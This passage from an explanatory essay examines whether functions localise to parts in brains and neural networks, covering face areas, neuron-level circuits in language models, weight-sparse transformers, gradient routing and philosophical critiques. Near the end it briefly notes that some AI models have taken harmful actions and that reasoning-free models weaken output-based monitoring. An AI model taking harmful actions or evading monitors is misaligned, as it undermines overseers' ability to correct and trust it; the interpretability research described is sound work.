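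The more serious challenge concerns what the area does. Turning a face upside down makes it much harder to recognise, more so than for most other objects. This suggests that people recognise faces holistically, from the arrangement of the features. After Isabel Gauthier and colleagues taught people to recognise invented objects called greebles, the FFA responded more strongly to upright greebles than it did in untrained people, but not to upside-down ones. Greebles look rather like faces, so this result alone is weak evidence. But researchers have since reported responses to cars in car experts, birds in bird experts and medical scans in radiologists. In chess experts, positions from real games activated the area but isolated pieces did not.

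On this view, the area's function is to recognise familiar kinds of object by their overall arrangement, and faces are the kind that nearly everyone knows well. Unlike "sensorimotor integration", this description makes testable predictions, such as that the area should respond less to an expert's objects when they are upside down. If this is right, Kanwisher located the area correctly but described its function too narrowly. The imaging results leave the question open, because a response to cars is not evidence that a car expert needs the area to recognise them. A better test would be whether car experts recognise cars less well when the area is damaged or disrupted.

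### Single neurons in language models

Language models also contain units that look specialised, although nobody trained them to be easy to understand. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies often measured MLP blocks at the wrong point, using the block's output, which mixes all its neurons. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before the mixing, the circuits they needed were about 100 times smaller. Their explanation is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages the model to align features with neurons, whereas nothing encourages it to align features with the individual numbers in the output.

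One study tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents". About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of its preference for the right verb when the others were fixed at their averages. Removing those 200 eliminated almost all of that preference. This circuit of neurons may be specific to the sentence patterns used to find it, because the test sentences followed the same patterns and a neuron was counted separately at each position in the sentence. Li and Subramani found that few neurons recurred across examples of the tasks they studied.

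Arora and colleagues also asked an instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced 257 important neurons, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the group's strength changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital.

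That is good evidence that this neuron helps to turn a state into its capital. But the "say a capital" group has four neurons, so even here no neuron performs the function alone. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons partly because their descriptions made sense. They also acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### The claim that networks are already clean

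Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with a different job at each pole can still count as two clean units.

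Cammarata attributes most of the remaining variety to growth from one starting point. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata accepts that it depends on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations are included, so here too the list of functions partly determines the mapping.

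The essay is also the source of the *Lion King* riddle, in which removing 18 neurons changed the model's answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz reports that the probability of "Scar" was 0.24 without those neurons and 0.91 without 18 random ones. The group clearly matters to the answer, but the experiment doesn't show that the model needs all 18 neurons, or that they do nothing else.

A follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer numbers for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the tested neuron activations raised the model's average prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. Given a short written description of a neuron, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether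 the neuron would fire in a passage. However, the comparison was with random text, which is often easy to rule out. A harder test would use passages on closely related subjects.

A neuron's function can also look simpler when judged by what it adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have little in common, but the neuron reuses one operation, adding "John" in both cases. Among the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

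In the same study, Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. Neurons can therefore map almost one-to-one to operations while a behaviour such as recalling a fact still depends on many of them.

Larger models do not necessarily rely on fewer neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models had to keep per token to limit the rise in error to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. A low percentage can still be far too many neurons for a person to follow.

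### Networks with very few connections

Instead of searching an ordinary network for separate functions, researchers can train one in a way that favours them. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI by removing most of the connections:

1. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in Python code.
2. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero.
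3. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number allowed. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero.
4. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task, fixing everything outside it at its average activation.

A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few places. Spreading a concept over ten places would take ten times as many connections as keeping it in one, and the weight limit makes connections scarce, so training favours compact arrangements. This scarcity was one of the conditions for expecting a one-to-one mapping.

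On average, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models (whose weights are mostly nonzero) that predicted code equally well. Keeping only the circuit preserved performance on its task, and removing it severely impaired that performance.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

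Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, then tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute the average. When they tried long lists, the full model made the predicted mistake. This strongly supports their explanation, because the failure had played no part in finding the circuit. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

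The separation is still incomplete. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them, so the same components may also contribute to other tasks. In more complex circuits, several nodes often jointly represent one concept while also doing other work. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect this kind of model ever to match the most capable ones.

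A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), looks at even smaller units, individual weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers have an understandable role on their own, far more than in dense models. It also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

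### Choosing where a network learns

Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, leaves the connections in place and controls which of them learn from which data. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of the changes that would reduce the error, and every weight moves accordingly. In gradient routing, the researcher first multiplies each change by a mask:

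New weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

The mask depends on the example. It is 1 for the weights that should learn from that example and 0 for the others.

Suppose a network's output is u + v, where u and v are weights in two different parts. Both start at zero, and the network has to learn to output 1. The error depends only on the sum, so ordinary training changes the two weights equally:

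| Training | u | v | Output without u | Output without v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Routed to u | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Both versions do the task perfectly, but only the second does it in one place. Ordinary training split the function up because keeping it together would not have reduced the error.

Cloud and colleagues did something similar with a network that compressed pictures of handwritten digits into a list of numbers. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the list and 5 to 9 to the other. A decoder that saw only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9 but not 0 to 4.

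Routing requires someone to label the data, and it limits each example to training only part of the network. It also controls only which part of the network learns from an example. If other data teaches the same skill, the other part may learn it too, which makes the mapping many-to-one. Because the whole network still runs on every example, v's part may also come to rely on what u's part has learned. Removing u's part would then damage more than the function the researcher wanted to remove.

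### How much depends on formation

The best evidence that formation matters comes from comparisons that change how a system develops and keep much else the same. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in which researchers had traced the curve detectors. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret in the original design, but 99 to 100% were after design changes that help deep layers learn. The network's size and the amount of training data stayed the same. Cammarata judged which neurons were easy to interpret, but a slightly generous standard could not explain so large a difference.

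Experience has a comparable effect on the brain. Viola describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys grew up without seeing faces. After two months, they lacked the usual cortical responses to faces and did not look at faces in the usual way. But visual experience cannot be the whole explanation, because in people blind from birth, part of the fusiform gyrus responds when they hear sounds that faces make, such as kissing, or touch 3D-printed faces. The area's connections may make it suitable for faces before any visual experience.

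In the successful cases, something keeps functions separate. In the visual cortex it is the layout of the retina, in sparse transformers the shortage of connections, and in gradient routing the mask. Small transformers trained on two sharply different rules also kept the rules largely separate. Separation can also arise without special training. Li and Subramani found components specific to addition in the ordinary language models they tested, and the "say a capital" neuron developed without anyone deliberately training for it.

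Whether components and behaviours map one to one therefore depends partly on how the system formed, so a clean mapping in one system is only weak evidence for a clean mapping in another that formed differently. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of transformer by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The dense model therefore has a direction in its activations that controls the choice of mark, but the experiment doesn't show whether any one component is responsible for it.

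## The argument against localisation-based explanation, and the replies

Critics of localisation can accept that a patch of visual cortex or a neuron in a sparse transformer has a clean function. They argue that brains and large networks mostly lack such functions, so naming a part does not explain what these systems do. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Localisation explains a behaviour only if parts and functions correspond stably.
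2. In complex systems, such as brains and large neural networks, they do not.
3. No acceptable change to the parts, the functions or the context restores a stable correspondence.
4. Therefore, localisation does not explain the behaviour of complex systems.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. How easy each premise is to defend depends on what "stably" means. On a strict reading, parts and functions match one to one in every person and context. On a lenient reading, a part only has to make the same contribution whenever certain stated conditions hold. Premise 2 is easier to defend on the strict reading and premise 1 on the lenient one, but the argument works only if "stably" means the same thing in both.

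### Three conclusions of rising strength

Critics draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and weaker conclusions need fewer premises:

| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No located mechanism is the only one that can produce the behaviour | The many-to-one half of premise 2 |
| Nobody can understand a part without the rest of the system | Evidence for premise 2 that context changes what parts do, and the claim in premise 3 that adding a context variable does not help |
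| Mechanistic explanation itself fails | All three premises, and a fourth: a mechanistic explanation has to assign functions to parts |

The claim that no mechanism is unique does not depend on premise 1, because it is not about explanation. If two circuits can each do a task, neither is the only mechanism for it, whether or not naming one of them explains anything.

Context dependence alone does not show that researchers need to study the whole system. If one chemical determines what a neuron does, they can study the neuron and the chemical together and ignore the rest of the brain. Critics also have to show that no short list of conditions would be enough to determine what a component does.

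The extra premise in the last row is less controversial than it looks. Burnston defends mechanistic explanation and the philosopher Michael Silberstein attacks it, but they agree that it depends on decomposition and localisation.

### What the critics propose instead

Westlin and colleagues identify three assumptions behind most brain imaging. The localisation assumption is that all instances of a category such as fear come from one dedicated "neural ensemble", which may be a region, a network or a distributed pattern. The one-to-one assumption is that this ensemble belongs to that category alone, whoever the person is and however researchers measure it. The independence assumption is that the body, the surroundings and the rest of the brain may adjust the ensemble's activity but do not change its function.

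Westlin and colleagues propose instead that the whole brain contributes to each mental event, that many ensembles can produce the same kind of event, and that signals from the brain, body and world may be weak separately but strong in combination. They think this could explain some failures to replicate findings. If the link between brain and behaviour differs between people and occasions, researchers who treat the differences as error will keep getting inconsistent results. They recommend measuring the same person many times in varied situations, and point out that such studies could still find localised or one-to-one mappings where these exist. They leave open whether all the activity that scanners detect supports the behaviour.

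Noble and colleagues separate two questions that people often combine: whether a region is usually associated with a function, and whether the function is identical to something the region does. A region could be associated with language in most people without being necessary for it, just as most copies of a program might run on one kind of chip even though other kinds can run it. They therefore accept statistical regularities but reject reduction. They expect older, more automatic functions to be easier to localise, and accept that studying an area in relative isolation is sometimes useful.

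Neither group believes in equipotentiality, Lashley's idea that any area can do the work of any other. Westlin and colleagues note that involvement of the whole brain does not imply it, and Noble and colleagues doubt that any serious neuroscientist holds it.

Pessoa, in *The entangled brain*, imagines neuroscientists trying to list the function of every brain area. As research progresses, the entry for each area grows from one function to many, and nobody has completed such a list. Pessoa concludes that the functional unit is a group of neurons spread over several areas, rather than a single area, and that this group forms when a situation requires it and then breaks up. Areas A, B and C might usually work together, but in some contexts D might join them or replace B. The Brains Blog's *Entangled Brains* contrasts the brain with a car, which is highly integrated but has parts with well-defined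 functions. Pessoa acknowledges that his account is still a minority view in neuroscience.

According to Burnston, Silberstein and Anthony Chemero go further and argue that cognition depends on the organisation of whole networks, so decomposition and localisation cannot explain it. Silberstein and other colleagues have developed this into a theory called contextual emergence. One of their examples is a fluid in a container with a temperature difference across it. The particles form units that move in regular patterns, and these patterns constrain the particles and cancel out small disturbances in their movement. The container and the temperature difference produce the patterns, which nobody would find by studying particles one at a time.

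They also appeal to topological properties, which concern how a network is connected, not what it is made of. In a "rich club", for example, the best-connected nodes are also densely connected to one another. Brains can have this structure, and so can systems made of entirely different parts. They argue that if the structure explains how a system behaves, the explanation does not need to assign a function to each part. Of the critics discussed here, only they clearly conclude that mechanistic explanation fails.

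### Does explanation need a stable correspondence?

Premise 1 is false on the strict reading. Suppose a faulty heater burns down a house. Many other things could have started the fire, and the heater normally does something else, but it still explains this fire. Similarly, damage to a region can explain why one patient lost a skill, even if other people use a different region for it. Noble and colleagues count surgical planning among the promising uses of localisation. A surgeon needs to know which tissue this patient uses for language, even if the next patient uses different tissue.

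A general explanation has to apply to new cases, so it needs some stability, but a statistical regularity may be enough. If nine people in ten use the same region for a task, naming that region helps explain how most people do it, though it is wrong about the rest. Noble and colleagues accept such regularities, so they allow localisation more explanatory power than their general position suggests.

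Druckmann and Rust (2023), in *Unraveling the entangled brain*, defend studying single areas on different grounds. They agree with Pessoa that many brain functions arise from interactions, and that studying parts in isolation may often fail to show how the brain does something. But recordings from single areas have shown researchers what needs explaining. Activity that persists during a delay suggested how the brain holds a short-term memory, and activity that gradually ramps up suggested how it accumulates evidence for a decision.

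They compare this with the history of temperature. Scientists had to start measuring temperature before they had a good theory of it, and then used measurement and theory to improve each other. A localisation can likewise be a step towards an explanation even if it is not itself an explanation. This reply does not refute premise 1, but it is a good reason to keep localisation as a research method, which is also how Bechtel and Richardson saw it.

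### A view that few people hold

Some neuroscientists complain that the critics are attacking a straw man, because hardly anyone still believes in one-to-one mapping. Noble and colleagues describe how heated the dispute became. A social media post about the paper by Westlin and colleagues drew more than 700,000 views, and a response by Kanwisher drew more than 500,000.

Noble and colleagues reply that although the objections are decades old, researchers still commonly search for the specific regions behind a complex behaviour or disorder. Sadaghiani and Alderson (2023) argue similarly in *Tangling with the Entangled Brain* that neuroscientists recognise that the brain is a complex system but mostly do not design their experiments accordingly. A researcher can reject one-to-one mapping in principle and still use a statistical threshold so strict that only a few isolated spots remain on the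 brain map.

This reply is fair, but the complaint also raises a difficulty for the critics. If most researchers already accept that parts and functions do not map one to one, both sides accept premise 2 on the strict reading. The critics then need a separate reason to think that localisation requires a one-to-one mapping. It is not enough to show that some researchers design experiments as if it did, because they could change their designs and keep their explanations.

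Some of the evidence for premise 2 is also weaker than it seems. Pessoa points out that about 60% of pairs of cortical areas in macaques are directly connected. But near decomposability depends on the strength of connections as well as their number, and Pessoa mentions that connections are weaker between areas further apart. Observations of what parts do, such as the depth signals in area MT or the patients who named pictures using unusual areas, are better evidence.

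These observations support "often" rather than "always" in premise 2, because the clean mappings in the visual cortex and in some language models are exceptions. With that wording, the argument shows at most that localisation often fails to explain, and researchers have to settle each case separately.

### Can context be part of a mechanism?

Burnston's reply mainly targets premise 3. He rejects what he calls atomism, the idea that researchers must first find out what each part does by itself and only then explain the system as a combination of these parts. Without that requirement, localisation can survive changes of context, as long as researchers can find the mechanism behind those changes.

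Burnston uses fear learning as an example. An animal that has learned to fear a signal can later learn that it is harmless in a particular place. Damage to the hippocampus disrupts this later learning. If the damage occurs after that learning, the animal has trouble showing the fear again in places where the signal is still a threat. On Burnston's account, the hippocampus recognises the context and controls whether the amygdala expresses the fear. This evidence is better than that from the correlational experiments on monkeys because it comes from lesions.

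Burnston also discusses a study of the brain's rich club, a group of highly connected areas. These areas received similar amounts of input at rest and during tasks, but influenced other areas much more during tasks, so they may act as a control system that organises the other areas. The evidence is correlational, and Burnston calls the explanation sketchy, but the study suggests that even a topological property can involve parts with different roles.

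Silberstein objects that mechanists can accommodate such complexity only by weakening decomposition and localisation so much that the mechanists are describing contextual emergence under another name. Burnston replies that the two sides still give researchers different advice. Mechanists think it is always better to look for lower-level mechanisms as well, a principle Burnston calls "pragmatic downward pull". In schizophrenia, for example, the rich club is disrupted. Silberstein and colleagues would explain psychiatric conditions by the network's organisation, whereas Burnston would also ask how the disruption changes what particular areas do.

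We can test more directly whether localisation has survived in a given case by checking whether naming the part still helps to predict the function once the context is known. A difference in advice does not settle the question. Naming the part did help in the earlier example with two states, and it seems to help in the fear example, because the hippocampus and the amygdala have different roles in the same context. But if the context is the activity of the whole brain, naming a part adds nothing to the prediction, and Silberstein's objection is right. Premise 3 is therefore false for some behaviours, and whether it is true for many others remains open.

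### The argument applied to AI

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar case against mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal mechanisms, in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the publication AI Frontiers. They give four reasons to expect it to fail:

- **Complexity.** Meteorologists do not predict the weather by tracking every molecule. They study larger patterns, and researchers should treat AI models in the same way.
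- **Compression.** The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, but a person can grasp only a short explanation. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same.
- **Exceptions.** A short explanation leaves out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.
- **Track record.** Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers had set layers of the model to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

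In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer the charge of reductionism. Biologists describe mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules without treating the smallest as the most important or real. A meteorologist who explains a storm by the meeting of warm and cold air is also describing a mechanism, one with large parts. Complexity is therefore a reason to choose the size of the parts carefully rather than to stop looking for them.

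The argument from compression applies to a complete explanation of a model, but most localisations concern only one behaviour. A paragraph can explain how to look up a name in a phone book but cannot list all the numbers. A model may store a vast number of facts and retrieve many of them by a mechanism that is easy to describe. Some behaviours may still have no short explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, programmers would have solved the problem long ago.

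An explanation can also reveal exceptions. When Gao and colleagues worked out how a sparse transformer closes brackets, they predicted that it would fail on very long lists, and it did. The model was small and the task simple, but the result is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from exceptions.

The track record is the most persuasive of the four reasons, because a method that gives the same explanation for a trained and a random network has not explained what training produced. But Hendrycks and Hiscott wrote before the sparse transformer work and most of the recent work on single neurons. The later results are more precise, though they do not yet meet the practical goal of making advanced models safe.

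Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that because a model can lose entire layers and keep much of its behaviour, its parts must matter less than their organisation. This does not follow, because removing a part also has no effect when another part can do the same job. They propose representation engineering instead, in which researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control the model. But such a pattern is also a component, just more spread out than a neuron. If the pattern for honesty, say, reliably makes a model more honest, then switching from neurons to patterns has restored a useful correspondence between components and behaviours. Their proposal therefore counts against premise 3, which they would need in order to reject every kind of localisation.

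### No single true decomposition

Williams and colleagues also criticise the assumption, held by some supporters of mechanistic interpretability, that a network has a unique natural set of parts and researchers only have to find it. They call this the "One True Decomposition" and think it makes some results look more troubling than they are. For example, feature splitting in sparse autoencoders seems to be a failure if there is one correct list of features, but without that assumption a coarse list may suit one purpose and a fine list another.

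They propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Someone who wants to detect deception may need a different decomposition from someone who wants to know how a model generalises. This is a form of explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often requires several models made for different purposes. It is compatible with the claim that no mechanism is unique, but not with the claim that mechanistic explanation fails.

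Burnston distinguishes two kinds of pluralism. On the "division-of-labour" view, different questions need different kinds of explanation. A mechanism might explain how the brain forms a memory, while a network's structure explains why the memory survives the loss of some neurons. On the "integrative" view, a single question may need both kinds. To explain why the memory survives, researchers would also have to find out what the remaining neurons do. Silberstein's case is stronger on the division-of-labour view, because a question about robustness might then need no mechanism. Burnston argues that critics tend to assume this view without defending it. Noble and colleagues prefer a view closer to the integrative one, in which explanations that refer to genes, brains, minds and societies eventually fit together.

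Pluralism works best when the explanations are at different levels, because an account of a cell does not compete with an account of its molecules. It helps less with rivals at the same level, such as the two algorithms that matched the tiny XOR network equally well. A pluralist can keep both algorithms as long as they give the same predictions for every intervention that matters. If their predictions differ for some further intervention, researchers can test it, and both predictions cannot be true even if the two explanations serve different purposes.

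Some limit of this kind is necessary because unrestricted maps let researchers match almost any algorithm to almost any network. A decomposition that fits only because the map is so flexible should not count as one of several good explanations.

### Research teams change their aims

Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could address directly, measuring its progress with experiments. Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to work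 that could improve safety immediately or within about 18 months.

Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms proved difficult to produce. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that do this. These tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard.

A related tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If a model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good readout might show "Texas" before the answer appeared. This would localise the information to a layer, but not the function that produced it, because researchers still wouldn't know which heads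 or neurons had put "Texas" there.

The change at Anthropic is evidence that a full decomposition is hard to achieve, but Lindsey also gives reasons unrelated to whether it is possible. Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output is becoming a less reliable way to monitor them. Some models have also taken harmful actions that the team needs to investigate now. A team could make the same choice for these reasons while believing that a full decomposition would eventually succeed.

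### Explanations that do not need uniqueness

Several kinds of explanation remain available when more than one mechanism can produce a behaviour. Each gives up something that an ordinary localisation would provide:

| Form of explanation | What it describes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A class of equivalent circuits | What all the working circuits share and how they can differ | Which of them a particular system uses |
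| An algorithm without a location | The steps from input to output | Which damage would stop the behaviour |
| Population dynamics | How patterns across many neurons change over time | What each neuron contributes |
| Prediction and control | What the system will do and how to change it | Often, why it does so |

In the lobster simulations, the circuits that produced a realistic rhythm form a class of equivalent circuits, and nearly all of them had a weak synapse from the LP neuron to the PY neuron. This is a general fact about how such a circuit can work, though it does not identify the circuit in any one animal. Which circuits belong to the class also depends on how strict the test for a realistic rhythm is.

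Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, suggest a statistical way to handle such classes. The title refers to a 2009 study that scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis found "active" spots because it ran so many tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. Methods for interpreting AI can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues would therefore treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty and test it against alternatives. They also stress identifiability, meaning whether the available kind of data could single out one explanation. If it cannot, repeating the experiment will not help, and researchers should report the whole class or find a different experiment.

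An algorithm can stay the same when its location changes. For example, two models could use different heads to carry out the three steps proposed for the indirect object task. Researchers can also test those steps without referring to heads. If both names occur twice, a model that only discarded repeated names would have to guess, and would be wrong half the time. GPT-2 small did get worse on such sentences, but it still preferred the right name more than three quarters of the time, so it must use other information too. To predict what an ablation will do, though, researchers have to connect the steps to components again. Williams and colleagues mention causal abstraction, a framework that formalises how high-level and low-level descriptions of a network relate.

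Population dynamics describes the activity of many neurons as several overlapping patterns. Suppose that two neurons fire at rates of 6 and 4, that the sum of the rates stores a memory, and that the difference does not matter to it:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a disturbance | 6 | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| Just after it | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| Later | 4 | 6 | 10 | −2 |

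Neither neuron returns to its original firing rate, but the memory recovers because the sum of the two rates does. Someone who recorded from only one neuron would miss this.

Druckmann and colleagues found something similar in mice, in the motor area that helps the animals remember which way to lick. When the researchers disturbed the area with light, the activity patterns linked to memory were robust but other patterns were not. The robustness depended on interactions between the matching areas in the two hemispheres. This explains how the memory survives without assigning it to particular neurons, but the explanation still relies on localisation at the scale of brain areas.

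Prediction and control are the most practical standards, but a claim can meet either without explaining the behaviour. A barometer helps to predict a storm, but moving its needle does not change the weather. ROME can edit facts successfully at almost any layer, so a successful edit does not show where a fact is stored. A better standard is to predict the effects of untried interventions, because a correlation or a lucky edit is unlikely to meet it.

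How much explanation someone needs depends on what they will use it for. A monitor that detects dangerous behaviour may be useful without showing what caused it, just as a smoke alarm can save lives without showing what started the fire. Investigators who want to know why a model took a harmful action need to know which internal states caused it, even if other states could have caused the same action.
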